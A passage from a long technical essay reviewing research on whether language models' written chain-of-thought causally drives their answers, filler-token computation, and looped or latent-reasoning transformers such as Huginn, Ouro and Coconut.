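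### What would show a commitment

A better experiment would edit the activations only once, just before the reasoning starts, and then make the edited and unedited models continue from the same written reasoning. Later tokens can still attend to the edited state through the KV cache. If the final choice flips even though the text is identical, the early state controls the choice without having to change the text. If it flips only when the model can write different reasoning, the early state may be only a leaning that the reasoning develops.

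The researchers should also give the unedited model a chain of thought that contains a strong new argument against the predicted choice. If the model had already firmly committed to that choice, it should still make it. If the prediction was only a forecast of where deliberation would normally end, it should turn out wrong, because the new argument changes the deliberation.

None of these studies has run both parts on a reasoning model. Cox and colleagues steered at every token after the prompt, including the answer, and say that separating the two effects would require stopping the steering earlier. They came closer to the second part when they replaced the models' reasoning with a version that implied the wrong answer. This changed 52% to 78% of answers about anachronisms, depending on the model, but only 10% to 38% of answers about social judgments. The probes had predicted the answers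 almost perfectly in both tasks, so their accuracy is a poor guide to how easily altered reasoning can change an answer.

If an experiment did find a firm commitment before the text, the model would have made that decision before it wrote its reasoning. It might have compared alternatives while processing the prompt, or it might have reacted to a cue. Gong and colleagues' results look more like a reaction. The formatting instructions in the prompt create a strong tendency to call a tool, and verbs such as "discuss" suppress it. Sloman would call this competition between responses proto-deliberative.

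## Cutting, corrupting and replacing the written steps

If a model's written reasoning helps produce its answer, changing the reasoning should sometimes change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, based four tests on this idea. They cut the reasoning short, added a mistake to it, reworded it or replaced it with dots, and then asked the model for its answer.

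One of Lanham and colleagues' problems is about the imaginary Huhulians, 30% of whom own at least one TV. Of these owners, 24% have at least four. The model had to pick the percentage of all Huhulians with at least four TVs from .084%, 24%, 4.67%, 7.2% and 15.6%. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%. They printed the version with a mistake, and the other rows of the table show their remaining treatments applied to the same problem.

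| Treatment | What replaces the model's reasoning | What it would mean if the model still chose 7.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Cut short | 30% own at least one TV. | It didn't need the later steps |
| Mistake inserted | 30% own at least one TV, and 20% of those own four or more. | It ignored the mistake or corrected it |
| Reworded | Three in ten have a TV, and 24% of these have four or more. | It didn't depend on the exact wording |
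| Replaced with dots | ... ... ... ... | It needed only the extra tokens, or nothing at all |

After the mistake, the model calculated that 20% of 30% is 6%. This wasn't one of the choices, so it chose 4.67%, although 7.2% is slightly closer. The question still contained the correct figure of 24%, but the model used the number in its reasoning.

The results varied widely across eight multiple-choice tasks. Removing the reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Rewording the reasoning made little difference to accuracy on almost every task, so the specific wording probably didn't carry useful information beyond its plain meaning. Replacing the reasoning with dots didn't improve accuracy on any task.

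Written reasoning can also influence a model's answers without making them much more accurate. Cutting the reasoning short changed the most answers on AQuA, followed by LogiQA, a set of logic questions. Reasoning raised accuracy from 28% to 43% on AQuA, but by only one percentage point on LogiQA.

### Harder problems depend more on the text

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters more often changed its answer after reasoning than one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, models relied more on their written reasoning when there were more numbers to add. Both results make sense if a model relies on its reasoning when it can't easily solve the problem without it.

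Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on newer models. They started with reasoning that had led to a correct answer, changed one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

| Wrong answers after one altered step | School math (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
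|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma initially got 86.5% of the school math problems right, but 57.9% of the hard reasoning problems. Llama was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed the altered steps more often. When Jia and Mu changed only numbers and operations, Gemma went wrong 3.9% of the time on school math and 64.5% of the time on longer arithmetic problems, so the kind of edit doesn't explain the pattern.

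The exact rate for hard reasoning is less certain because the automatic labeling marked too many answers as wrong. In a random sample that people checked, the rate was 24% rather than 44%, still higher than for exam questions (15%) or school math (0%).

A model may follow an altered step without using the text to compute. Some of the edits only asserted a wrong answer confidently. Among the exam subjects, Gemma followed the edits most often on "global facts" (53.7%), whose questions mainly test recall. It may have adopted the false statement because its own answer was uncertain, much as models follow a hint from a professor. The arithmetic results are better evidence of computation in the text, because there the model had to use the altered number in further steps.

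A model that answers correctly despite a mistake inserted into its reasoning may still have used the text. It may have ignored the mistake, or it may have noticed and fixed it, which requires reading the text. Jia and Mu had a language model sort these cases, and the share it counted as ignoring the mistake ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the instructions it was given. Rewarding models when inserted errors change their answers treats correction as a failure, and according to *CRoS* (2026), models rewarded this way learn to explore and correct themselves less. Models rewarded for changing their answers when the reasoning is cut short write less informative reasoning and guess more.

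DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the only one of the three models trained in long reasoning, rarely followed the altered steps. But the researchers altered the explanation it writes after its long reasoning ends, so its low rates are weak evidence of whether it needs that reasoning.

### Sentences that change the course of the reasoning

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied the reasoning of a related model with 14 billion parameters. They chose ten difficult math problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences.

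For each sentence, the researchers had the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it. When the model started from just before, it wrote a new sentence, and the researchers kept only the runs where the new sentence had a different meaning from the original. They then measured how far the final answers differed, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(a) log [p(a) / q(a)], where p(a) is the share of runs that ended in answer a without the original sentence and q(a) is the share with it. The divergence would be zero if the sentence made no difference to the answers, and about 0.38 if it raised the share of correct answers from 40% to 80% and all the wrong answers were the same.

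Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps had larger effects than sentences that calculated something. But calculations had the largest effect under an older method, which interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once.

These results are compatible because planning sentences determine which calculations the model does, and those calculations produce the answer. For example, once the model has written a plan to convert a number to decimal, it will do the conversion even if someone deletes its first line of working, so deleting that line has little effect on the final answer. But the model still needs the result of the conversion, and it may fail if it has to answer before working it out.

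One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. In sentence 13, it began to convert the number to decimal instead, and its chance of eventually getting the right answer rose sharply. Making it answer right then would not have shown this improvement, because it hadn't yet done the conversion. It got 419,430 and calculated ⌊log₂ 419,430⌋ + 1 = 19. It then noticed that 19 conflicted with 20, checked its arithmetic, and found that the first method had counted a leading zero.

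To see which sentences depended on which, the researchers blocked attention to one sentence at a time and measured how this changed the model's predictions for later ones. Blocking the sentence where the model decided to recheck its answer of 20 changed its predictions for both the sentence that noted the conflict and the one that explained it. So the model seems to have used its earlier text to find and resolve the conflict. However, this is a single example, and blocking attention puts the network in a state that did not occur in training.

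Other parts of a long response may contribute much less to the answer. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) cites a study in which models similar to OpenAI's o1 reached the right answer in their first solution more than 92% of the time, yet spent about 40% of their tokens on later solutions. Those later solutions could still help in the remaining cases, which a model can't identify in advance.

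### Models trained to reason badly

Tests like these are easier to trust if they can detect a known defect. In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) therefore trained defects into versions of Olmo-3-7B-Think. They used three kinds of puzzle that another small model solved at most 18% of the time without written reasoning and at least 92% of the time with it.

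One version of the model received the answer with the question and learned to write reasoning anyway. Another wrote its reasoning in a code that replaced numbers and key terms with other words. A third wrote about an unrelated puzzle before answering. For example, it might work through calendar dates and then answer a question about a string of 0s and 1s.

The researchers compared the probability of the model's answer after its own reasoning, p, with its probability without the reasoning, q. They defined the necessity of the reasoning as (log p − log q) / −(log p + log q). If removing the reasoning cuts the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, necessity is 0.91, and if the probability stays the same, necessity is zero. They used similar scores for rewording the reasoning and for replacing it with reasoning about another puzzle. The table shows how they expected the answer's probability to change.

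| Type of reasoning | Removed | Reworded | Replaced with unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| In code | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| About an unrelated puzzle | Falls | Little change | Little change |
| Written to justify a known answer | Little change | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

Each test broadly detected the defect it was designed to find, although the rewording signal sometimes faded later in training. The known-answer case was unusually easy because the prompt still contained the answer when the researchers removed the reasoning. A model that worked out the answer internally could be harder to detect. The second and third versions also had trouble staying accurate, as we would expect on puzzles where the content of the reasoning matters.

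Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, edited activations instead of text. In five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, they compared the activations at the answer when the model replied directly with those when it reasoned first. They split these activations into features and removed the features shared by both runs from the direct run. This lowered the probability of the answer almost as much as removing an equal number of the most active features, while removing random other features had almost no effect.

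The amount of overlap barely predicted the size of this effect. When overlap was above the median, the effect was above its own median 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. So finding similar representations in the two runs is not enough to show how much they matter.

However, this experiment can't show that the model's answers depended on the text, because Wang and colleagues used only questions where the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Some of the shared features may also represent the answer the model is about to give.

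### A problem that dots can solve

Replacing reasoning with dots tests whether the model needs the content of its text or only the extra columns that the tokens create. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) describes a task where the columns were enough. The model receives a list of two-digit codes, such as A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. It has to decide whether any three add up to 00, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. Here B, C and D do, because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both equal 10.

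They trained a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters on this kind of task. It reached 100% accuracy with dots between the question and the answer, but without them it failed on the longer lists, even after five times as many training steps.

The network can split the work among the dots. In one layer, each dot's column adds a different pair of codes, and one of them computes B + C = 83. In the next layer, that column searches the list for a code that gives 00 when added to 83, and finds D. The answer token then checks whether any column found a match. A list of 4 codes has 6 pairs and a list of 12 has 66, but the network can process all the pairs at once.

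This is a small exhaustive search that doesn't appear in the text. The model learned it only when its training included both dots and written solutions that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, so that each sum could be computed separately. Training on written solutions whose later steps depended on earlier results didn't teach it to use the dots.

### Meaningless tokens in current models

Later large models benefit from filler without special training. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that giving Claude Opus 4.5 five copies of each competition problem raised its accuracy from 45.2% to about 51%, as much as filler did. The earliest model with a measurable benefit was Claude Opus 3. One of the problems asks how many ways the police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. Given five copies of the problem, Opus 4.5 found the answer, 7 × 5 × 3 = 105,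 without writing any steps.

Adding more filler eventually stops helping. With a count to 3,000 as filler, Opus 4.5 solved 50.2% of the problems, slightly fewer than with a count to 300. With written reasoning, it solved 90.6%. So on at least 39% of the problems, it succeeded with written reasoning and failed with filler, and a shortage of tokens can't explain the difference.

Repeating the problem may help for a reason that doesn't apply to dots. At each token in the first copy, the model can't use anything that comes later in the problem, but throughout the second copy it can use the whole problem. Pfau and colleagues designed another task around this difficulty, in which the last token of the input determined how to decode everything before it. The model reached 94% when it could go through the input again.

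*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested filler on 13 models. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy by 11 points on arithmetic and 10 points on multiplying four-digit numbers. Opus 4.6 went from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but the researchers couldn't insert the filler into its response, so selection effects may have inflated this figure. GPT-5.5 already scored at least 98.5% on both tasks without filler, and GLM-5 didn't improve significantly on either.

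The type of filler mattered a great deal for some models. Lists of animals or fruits reduced Qwen3.5-397B's multiplication score from about 90% to nearly zero, because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones. In a smaller Qwen model, some kinds of filler improved multiplication even when the researchers prevented the filler columns from attending to the question. Those columns can't have been working on the problem, so the benefit must have come from something else, such as a change in how the model distributed its attention. A gain from filler therefore doesn't by itself prove hidden computation.

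### Reading the sums inside the dots

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for the computation in the models' activations. They gave DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" (74 + 6 = 80), followed by filler dots. They then applied the network's final step to the activations at every layer and every dot to see which number each one made most likely.

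In DeepSeek V3, the first number was strongest over the first few dots and the second over later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer when the model answered correctly. When it answered incorrectly, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

The researchers tested whether the model used these numbers by copying keys and values in the KV cache from one question to another, only at the dots. In each of 500 pairs of questions, the model had to add the same number to two different facts, such as the ages at which two people died. With 100 dots, copying raised the answer to the question the keys and values came from from 96th to 11th place among the model's predictions, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time.

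In the questions with two facts, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was most readable had 93% of the effect of copying all the dots, while copying the other 41 positions had little effect. The dots therefore contained intermediate results that the model used, though the low rate of complete swaps suggests that it also relied on information elsewhere.

Filler raised accuracy most on chains of equations, where each variable depends on the one before. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these rose from 31% to 61%. The intermediate values appeared at successively higher layers, in the same order as when the model answered without filler, but spread across the filler dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it.

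### More columns, the same number of layers

This difference arises because a value that the model writes down re-enters at the first layer, so the next step can use all the layers again. A dot doesn't carry the value back, so the remaining steps have to fit into the layers above the one where the value appeared.

The same applies when the model writes the dots itself, as Kimi K2.5 can. The software has to run the network again for each dot, but the model would have written the same dots for any question, so they contain no information about what the previous pass computed.

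*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that an idealized transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve exactly the problems in TC0 if the amount of filler can grow as any fixed power of the input length. Without filler, such a transformer is also limited to problems in TC0. The proof uses the extra columns to store possible combinations. To consider every combination of k positions in an input of length n, the model needs about n^k columns, much as the small network used a dot for each pair of codes.

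Filler can therefore help with problems that have many independent parts, and it may help a model make better use of the layers it has. DeepSeek V3's improvement on the chains of equations doesn't conflict with the theory, because the chains were short enough for the model to solve within its layers. But if TC0 and NC1 differ, no practical amount of filler will let a model solve the cup game for lists of every length, as written steps can.

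### When the text does the work

A model uses its written reasoning to compute the answer when it fails without that reasoning, does no better with filler in its place, and reaches a correspondingly different answer when a step is changed. Long arithmetic in Gemma comes closest to meeting all these conditions, although nobody tested it with filler. In such cases the text passes the test of *used intermediate results* as clearly as any internal representation does, and the model can take as many steps as the problem needs.

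If unrelated words or dots work as well as the written reasoning, the text only provides room for more computation. Real reasoning provides this room too, so while a sentence is about one part of a problem, a model could use the computation at its tokens to work on another part. Cutting the sentence would then remove both its content and this hidden work, and the drop in accuracy wouldn't show which one mattered. Only replacing the sentence with something of similar length can separate the two effects.

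On easy questions, the model would often give the same answer without the written steps. A response can also contain a plan that determines the answer, calculations that the plan requires, and a final check that does not affect the answer.

The best example of *compared alternatives* here is the base-16 problem, where the model wrote two answers, detected that they conflicted and worked out which was wrong. But it was choosing between answers to a fixed question, and the researchers didn't change one of them to see whether the conflict disappeared. Jia and Mu edited comparisons, for instance by ruling out the correct option, but this directly changes the verdict on an option rather than a reason for that verdict, such as how long a train takes.

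## Models that loop internally instead of writing

When a model writes down an intermediate result, the result returns to the first layer and every layer can work on it again. Some researchers have built language models that send results back without writing them. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. Other models use the final vector of one pass as the input to the next. Both designs add serial steps, as a written chain of thought does. If long written reasoning can be deliberation, these models might be able to deliberate without writing.

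### One block of layers, many times

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) trained Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers. Two entry layers turn the text x into vectors, e = P(x). A block of four layers then runs r times, each time computing a new state from e and the previous state, s_i = R(e, s_(i−1)). The starting state s₀ is random noise. Two exit layers turn the last state into probabilities for the next token, C(s_r). With 32 loops, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

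Geiping and colleagues compare the block to gradient descent, which improves an estimate by repeating one operation and has to use the data every time. For the same reason, the block receives e in every loop. The random start makes the block more likely to settle on the same result wherever it begins.

During training, the number of loops varied at random around an average of 32, so that the block would work with different numbers of loops. To save memory, the training procedure sent corrections back through only the last eight loops. In one failed training run, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, and it predicted text no better with 32 loops than with one.

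In the final model, extra loops helped, but by different amounts on different tasks.

| Huginn's accuracy | 1 loop | 8 loops | 16 loops | 32 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (pick the likeliest continuation) | 29% | 59% | 65% | 65% |
| WinoGrande (pick the noun that fits a gap) | 49% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24% | 25% | 29% | 31% |

Guessing would score 50% on WinoGrande and 25% on the other two. The HellaSwag scores for 8 and 16 loops come from *Looped Transformers*, a survey by Le, Doan and colleagues (2026). Geiping and colleagues' own table gives 45% and 49%, which doesn't fit their statement that eight loops nearly reach the peak on this test.

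Huginn's accuracy on the GSM8K word problems rose from 0% with one loop to 35% with 32. But it also wrote out its steps on these problems, so the loops were helping it write each token rather than replacing the text. On a set of science questions, it stopped improving after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt had no worked examples, after about 20 loops with one example, and after 32 loops with 25 or more examples. More loops seem useful when the model has more information to take into account.

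More loops also slow the model down. Le and colleagues report that Huginn produced 726 tokens per second with 8 loops and 201 with 32. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that standard software stores separate keys and values for each loop, so memory use grows with the number of loops. But unlike written steps, looping doesn't lengthen the sequence that the model has to reread. Feeding vectors back as extra inputs does lengthen it, according to *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026).

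### Combining facts better without storing more

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, trained two looped models called Ouro, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters. They used 7.7 trillion tokens, almost ten times as many as Huginn was trained on. The Ouro models loop their whole stack of layers instead of a block in the middle. The researchers started with eight loops but cut the number to four because training was unstable. On most benchmarks, the two models matched ordinary transformers with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

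In experiments on made-up biographies, small networks stored about two bits per parameter with or without loops, so looping didn't let them store more facts. But it made them much better at combining stored knowledge. Zhu and colleagues trained networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions with up to 24 operations, without writing any steps. A three-layer network got 11% right when it ran once and 92% when it ran four times. An ordinary 12-layer network, which does the same amount of computation as four runs of the three-layer network, got 35%.

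This fits the explanation that early models failed two-hop questions because they identified the bridge entity too late. A looped network can return to the lower layers on its next loop, so it needs to learn each fact only once.

The looped language models researchers have released are still small. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) mentions several with 1 to 3.5 billion parameters. If the reports about GPT-6 Astra's architecture are right, it is also a looped model, and presumably a far larger one.

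### Deciding when to stop

A looped model could spend more loops on difficult tokens, but it needs a rule for when to stop. Geiping and colleagues tried stopping Huginn when its probabilities for the next token barely changed between loops. This required no extra training, and Huginn scored about the same on a test of conversation. It stopped earliest on high school mathematics and took about 3.5 more loops on questions about moral scenarios. The rule therefore seems to measure how quickly a prediction settles, which may differ from how many steps of reasoning a question requires.

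Ouro learns when to stop looping. After each loop t, a small exit gate produces a probability λ_t of stopping there. The probability of having stopped by loop n is 1 − (1 − λ₁)(1 − λ₂)…(1 − λ_n), and the model stops once this passes a chosen threshold. For example, if the gate gives 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6 in the first three loops, the probability of having stopped is 0.2 after the first loop, 0.6 after the second and 0.84 after the third. With a threshold of 0.8, the model stops after the third loop.

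In a separate stage of training, the gate learns to continue if another loop would noticeably improve the prediction of the next token. With this gate, the smaller Ouro model scored about 66% on MMLU using an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% when it always used four. A much simpler rule, which ended the looping once the model's vectors had nearly stopped changing, scored within one or two points of the trained gate. Le and colleagues add that the released version of Ouro always runs all four loops, and the gate only selects which loop's prediction to use.

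The gate faintly resembles Sloman's meta-management because it monitors whether further processing is worthwhile. But it estimates only whether more processing would improve the next-token prediction, and it can't detect that an approach has failed and start another.

No stopping rule can help a model that never reaches the right answer. Le and colleagues describe how to check for this by counting the questions that a model gets right with at least one number of loops. If the count is low, the problem lies in what the loops compute, not in when they stop.

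Running a model for more loops than it used in training can also make it perform worse. On a set of olympiad problems, the larger Ouro reasoning model scored 19% with one loop, 76% with four and 39% with eight.

### Feeding a vector back as the next input

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a different kind of loop, called Coconut. The model uses its final vector as the next input, without first choosing a token. This vector, called a continuous thought, can carry far more information than a single token.

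Hao and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on written solutions. They then replaced the first written step with a continuous thought, then the first two steps, and so on until the model wrote only the answer. Another method, CODI, trains a model's internal states to match those of a model that writes its steps, according to *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026).

Coconut's best-known test uses logic puzzles about made-up categories, with statements such as "Every grimpus is a rorpus". The statements form a network, and the model has to find a path through it to the answer. In one puzzle, Alex is a lempus, a sterpus, a zhorpus and a grimpus, and only some of these categories lead to the answer. The version of GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning reached a dead end and invented a link, "Every yumpus is a rempus".

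To find out what the continuous thoughts contained, the researchers interrupted Coconut after one or two thoughts, made it continue in words, and recorded the probability of each possible next category. After one thought, the probabilities were spread over Alex's four categories, with "lempus" highest at 0.33. After two, "rorpus" had a probability of 0.87, although the path to it goes through "grimpus" instead of "lempus". Coconut followed a path to the wrong place when it was interrupted after one thought, but solved the puzzle when it was interrupted after two.

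Hao and colleagues interpret this as a breadth-first search, which explores all the paths one link at a time instead of following a single path to its end. They cite later theory on how one vector could do this. Suppose the first continuous thought is the sum of the vectors for "lempus", "sterpus", "zhorpus" and "grimpus". On the next pass, attention can find the statements about all four at once, and the model can output the sum of the vectors for the categories those statements lead to. After D passes, the sum can include everything up to D links from Alex. A written step can name only one category, leaving the others for later steps.

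However, Hao and colleagues' own comparisons raise doubts about whether GPT-2 relied on this kind of search.

| Accuracy of GPT-2 after different training | Logic puzzles | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at once | 76.7% | 16.5% |
| Writes its steps | 77.5% | 42.9% |
| Continuous thoughts | 97.0% | 34.1% |
| Gradual removal of steps, with identical pause tokens instead | 96.6% | 24.1% |
| Gradual removal of steps, with nothing instead | 95.5% | 21.6% |

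A pause token is the same every time, like a filler dot, so it carries no information from the previous pass. On the logic puzzles, GPT-2 did almost as well with pause tokens, or with nothing in their place, as it did with continuous thoughts. Nearly all the improvement on these puzzles therefore came from gradually removing the written steps during training. After this training, GPT-2 could solve most of the puzzles in a single pass through its layers. Continuous thoughts mattered more on GSM8K, where they beat pause tokens by ten points but still did worse than written steps.

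The probabilities of 0.33 and 0.87 also don't show that one vector held several paths. Every language model spreads probability over several words before it chooses one, and this can reflect uncertainty about the next word. Removing the part of the first thought that represents "grimpus" would be a stronger test. If the thought holds separate paths, "rorpus" should then disappear from the second thought while the other branches remain.

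### Taking steps or refining a guess

Extra loops can improve an answer in two ways. The model may work through a problem in steps, with each loop computing something the next one needs, or it may form a rough answer in the first loop and then refine it. Newton's method is an example of refinement. To find the square root of 2, it repeatedly replaces a guess x with (x + 2/x)/2, so a first guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. Each number depends on the one before, but they are all estimates of the final answer rather than separate steps toward it.

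If a model works in steps, its intermediate results should appear in order, editing one should change the later ones, and longer problems should take more loops.

*Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such an order in Huginn by giving it sums such as 2 * 3 + 1 and making it answer at once. If Huginn worked in steps, 6 should become readable before 7. In the 67 suitable sums that it got right, both numbers rose quickly in rank during the first few loops, and the final answer generally ranked higher. The two numbers often switched order at around the sixth loop, which the researchers couldn't explain.

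Loops also didn't replace written reasoning. When Huginn had to answer GSM8K problems without writing out its reasoning first, it got 3.1% right with 4 loops, 4.9% with 32 and 4.6% with 256. With written reasoning, it got at least 24.9%.

These results look more like refinement than stepwise reasoning, but Huginn may have been too weak for the test, since it got only 19% of the simple sums right. The readings also depended heavily on the method. The output of the block's fourth layer gave words such as "unity" and "friendships" when read directly, but digits when read through Huginn's exit layers. Steps could therefore be present in a form that neither method detected.

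In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) found much clearer steps in small networks they trained from scratch. Each network received the links of a cycle of 16 numbered nodes in random order and had to work out where a walk ended. For example, four hops from node 3 might go to 11, 6, 2 and finally 9. The training included no labels for the nodes in between.

In a network whose four layers ran eight times, probes found these nodes one after another, about one per loop. The researchers then copied in the network's state from a walk that started at a different node on the same cycle. The network finished the copied walk and gave that walk's answer. In two of three training runs, this worked every time if they copied the state after the second loop or later. The third run needed six loops.

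A network with 16 loops usually made one hop per loop and finished with loops to spare, while a network with only four loops made several hops in each.

Loops also made this procedure easier to learn. The looped four-layer network solved the task in all five training runs. An ordinary 32-layer network, with eight times as many parameters, never solved it with the same training, but succeeded in four of five runs at a lower learning rate. The looped network spread its solution out evenly, while the ordinary one took no visible steps for the first 25 layers, and then all the nodes in a four-hop walk became readable within a few layers.

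Looped networks can sometimes solve longer problems than those they trained on. Le and colleagues describe an experiment in which Kohli and colleagues trained a looped network on chains of up to 12 facts, and extra loops let it solve some longer chains.

*The Ignition Is Real, and It Lives at the Readout* (Lam-Muir, 2026) reports mixed evidence on whether a looped network works in steps. The network, which had 30 million parameters, learned 2,000 made-up facts and answered questions that chained up to ten of them. The correct answer typically became its top choice in the first loop for the shortest chains and in the fourth loop for the longest, as we would expect if it worked in steps. However, the entities in the middle of a chain never became readable as outputs.

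The answer also appeared suddenly. In a single loop, the top answer's lead over the runner-up typically grew by about 6 to 8 logits, and an increase of 6 logits multiplies the odds by about 400. This resembles the ignition that Anthropic's researchers reported in Claude, but this network had not been trained on human language. Lam-Muir concludes that the jump happens where the network's state becomes an output, and found no sign that the jump broadcasts the answer to the rest of the network. The network may have composed the answer gradually in a form that its output step couldn't decode. Lam-Muir didn't test stopping the network just before the jump.

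Zhu and colleagues argue that Ouro's loops also contribute to its reasoning, because its answers change between them. They asked it whether pairs of questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, and only 36% of its answers after the second loop matched those after the fourth. But two unrelated sets of yes-or-no answers with the same share of yeses would agree at least half the time. The lower figure suggests that Ouro shifted overall from one answer toward the other, which it could do without reconsidering each pair. The researchers also didn't edit Ouro's states, so this result can't show what caused the changes.

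How a model uses its loops may therefore depend on its training. Sesodia and colleagues trained their networks on walks of every length, in a task with one correct node at every hop. Ordinary text has no such structure, and they don't claim that similar steps would form without it.

### Looping and writing in theory

Zhu and colleagues compare how many steps each kind of reasoning needs to determine whether a path connects two points in a network. With known methods, the number of steps grows with n² for written tokens, D for continuous thoughts, and log D for loops, where n is the number of points in the network and D is the number of links in the longest of the shortest paths between points.

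Looping needs the fewest steps because each loop can double the length of the paths it covers by joining them in pairs, as the tree method for the cup game joins pairs of swaps. Continuous thoughts need more steps because they extend paths by one link at a time. Written reasoning needs the most because each token can record only a small part of the search.

The proof of this advantage requires the looped network to be wider for larger networks of points. It also assumes that every position can attend to every other, which isn't true of a standard language model. The looped network does much more computation in each step, so fewer steps don't necessarily mean less computation overall. Sesodia and colleagues cite Xu and Sato, who made a more general comparison and also found that looping can do more in parallel than a chain of thought can.

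*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) shows that a looped transformer can imitate a written chain of thought, reproducing m written steps in m loops if the model always chooses the most likely token. But Le and colleagues point out that this construction also needs m extra token positions, wider vectors and more attention heads.

Models can also combine looping and writing. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (Zhou and Lu, 2026) describes a looped transformer that can simulate any computer program and can replace written tokens with loops. With L loops per token, it needs about 1/L as many tokens and an attention window about 1/L as long. A calculation that takes 12,000 tokens without looping would take roughly 1,000 with 12 loops per token. The number of loops has a limit, which depends on how much memory the program uses.

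The construction works because each loop has its own store of keys and values from earlier tokens. The written text contains only every twelfth state of the calculation, and the stores hold the rest. Zhou and Lu assume that the input is already in the stores in the right arrangement, and they don't count the work needed to put it there. They conjecture that the length of a real model's visible reasoning may also be a poor guide to how many serial steps it took.

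Zhu and colleagues also tested a version of Ouro that saves memory during text generation by keeping only the keys and values from the fourth and last loop. Its GSM8K score fell only from 78.9% to 78.8%, whereas keeping only those from the first loop reduced it to 18.7%. With the fourth-loop entries, even the first loop over a new token can read what the fourth loop computed over earlier ones. In this version, a late result can therefore return to the lower layers through attention as well as through written tokens.

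### Whether repetition is enough

Looping removes the fixed limit on serial steps, so a looped model could meet the test of *open-ended duration*, but the looped language models studied so far meet it only partly. Huginn improves with more loops and then levels off, and Ouro gets worse after the fourth loop. Kohli and colleagues' network comes closer, because extra loops let it solve some longer problems. A model that always runs the same number of loops still has a fixed depth, so the theoretical limits on a forward pass still apply to it.

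Sesodia and colleagues' network passes the test of *used intermediate results*, since copying in a different state changed the rest of the walk. It does worse on *free recombination*. When they copied in a state from a prompt with a different cycle, the network should have continued from the copied node along the cycle in its own prompt, but it did so in only one of five training runs. In most runs, the state apparently wasn't a simple record of the current node that the network could use with any set of links.

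Walking around a cycle also doesn't require *represented possibilities* or *compared alternatives*, because only one node comes next at each hop. Coconut's logic puzzles are a better test for these. Alex is both a lempus and a grimpus, so the possibilities are lines of argument the model could follow rather than different states of the world. If a continuous thought held several lines of argument at once and later thoughts dropped the ones that failed, this would be a simple form of comparison, like the Sokoban agent's choice between routes.

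But a sum of category vectors would lose some of the structure that Sloman requires. It would record that the search had reached "rorpus", but not that it got there through "grimpus". To test whether a model compares paths, researchers could keep the puzzle and the first thought the same and replace "rorpus" in the second thought with a category that leads nowhere. If it does, it should then abandon "grimpus" and try another branch. Hao and colleagues read the probabilities but didn't edit the thoughts.

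Repetition alone doesn't make a mechanism deliberative. Newton's method repeats one operation, uses every intermediate result and can continue until the answer is as accurate as needed, but it only ever has one candidate, so it has nothing to compare. The winner-take-all network also loops without comparing anything. The Sokoban agent's choice counts as a comparison because its loops carry information about where each route leads.

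A deliberation of limited length doesn't need repetition either, as the unrolled chess program shows. The smaller Ouro model runs its 24 layers four times. An ordinary 96-layer transformer made of four copies of those layers would make every comparison that Ouro does.

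## Model and text as one deliberating system

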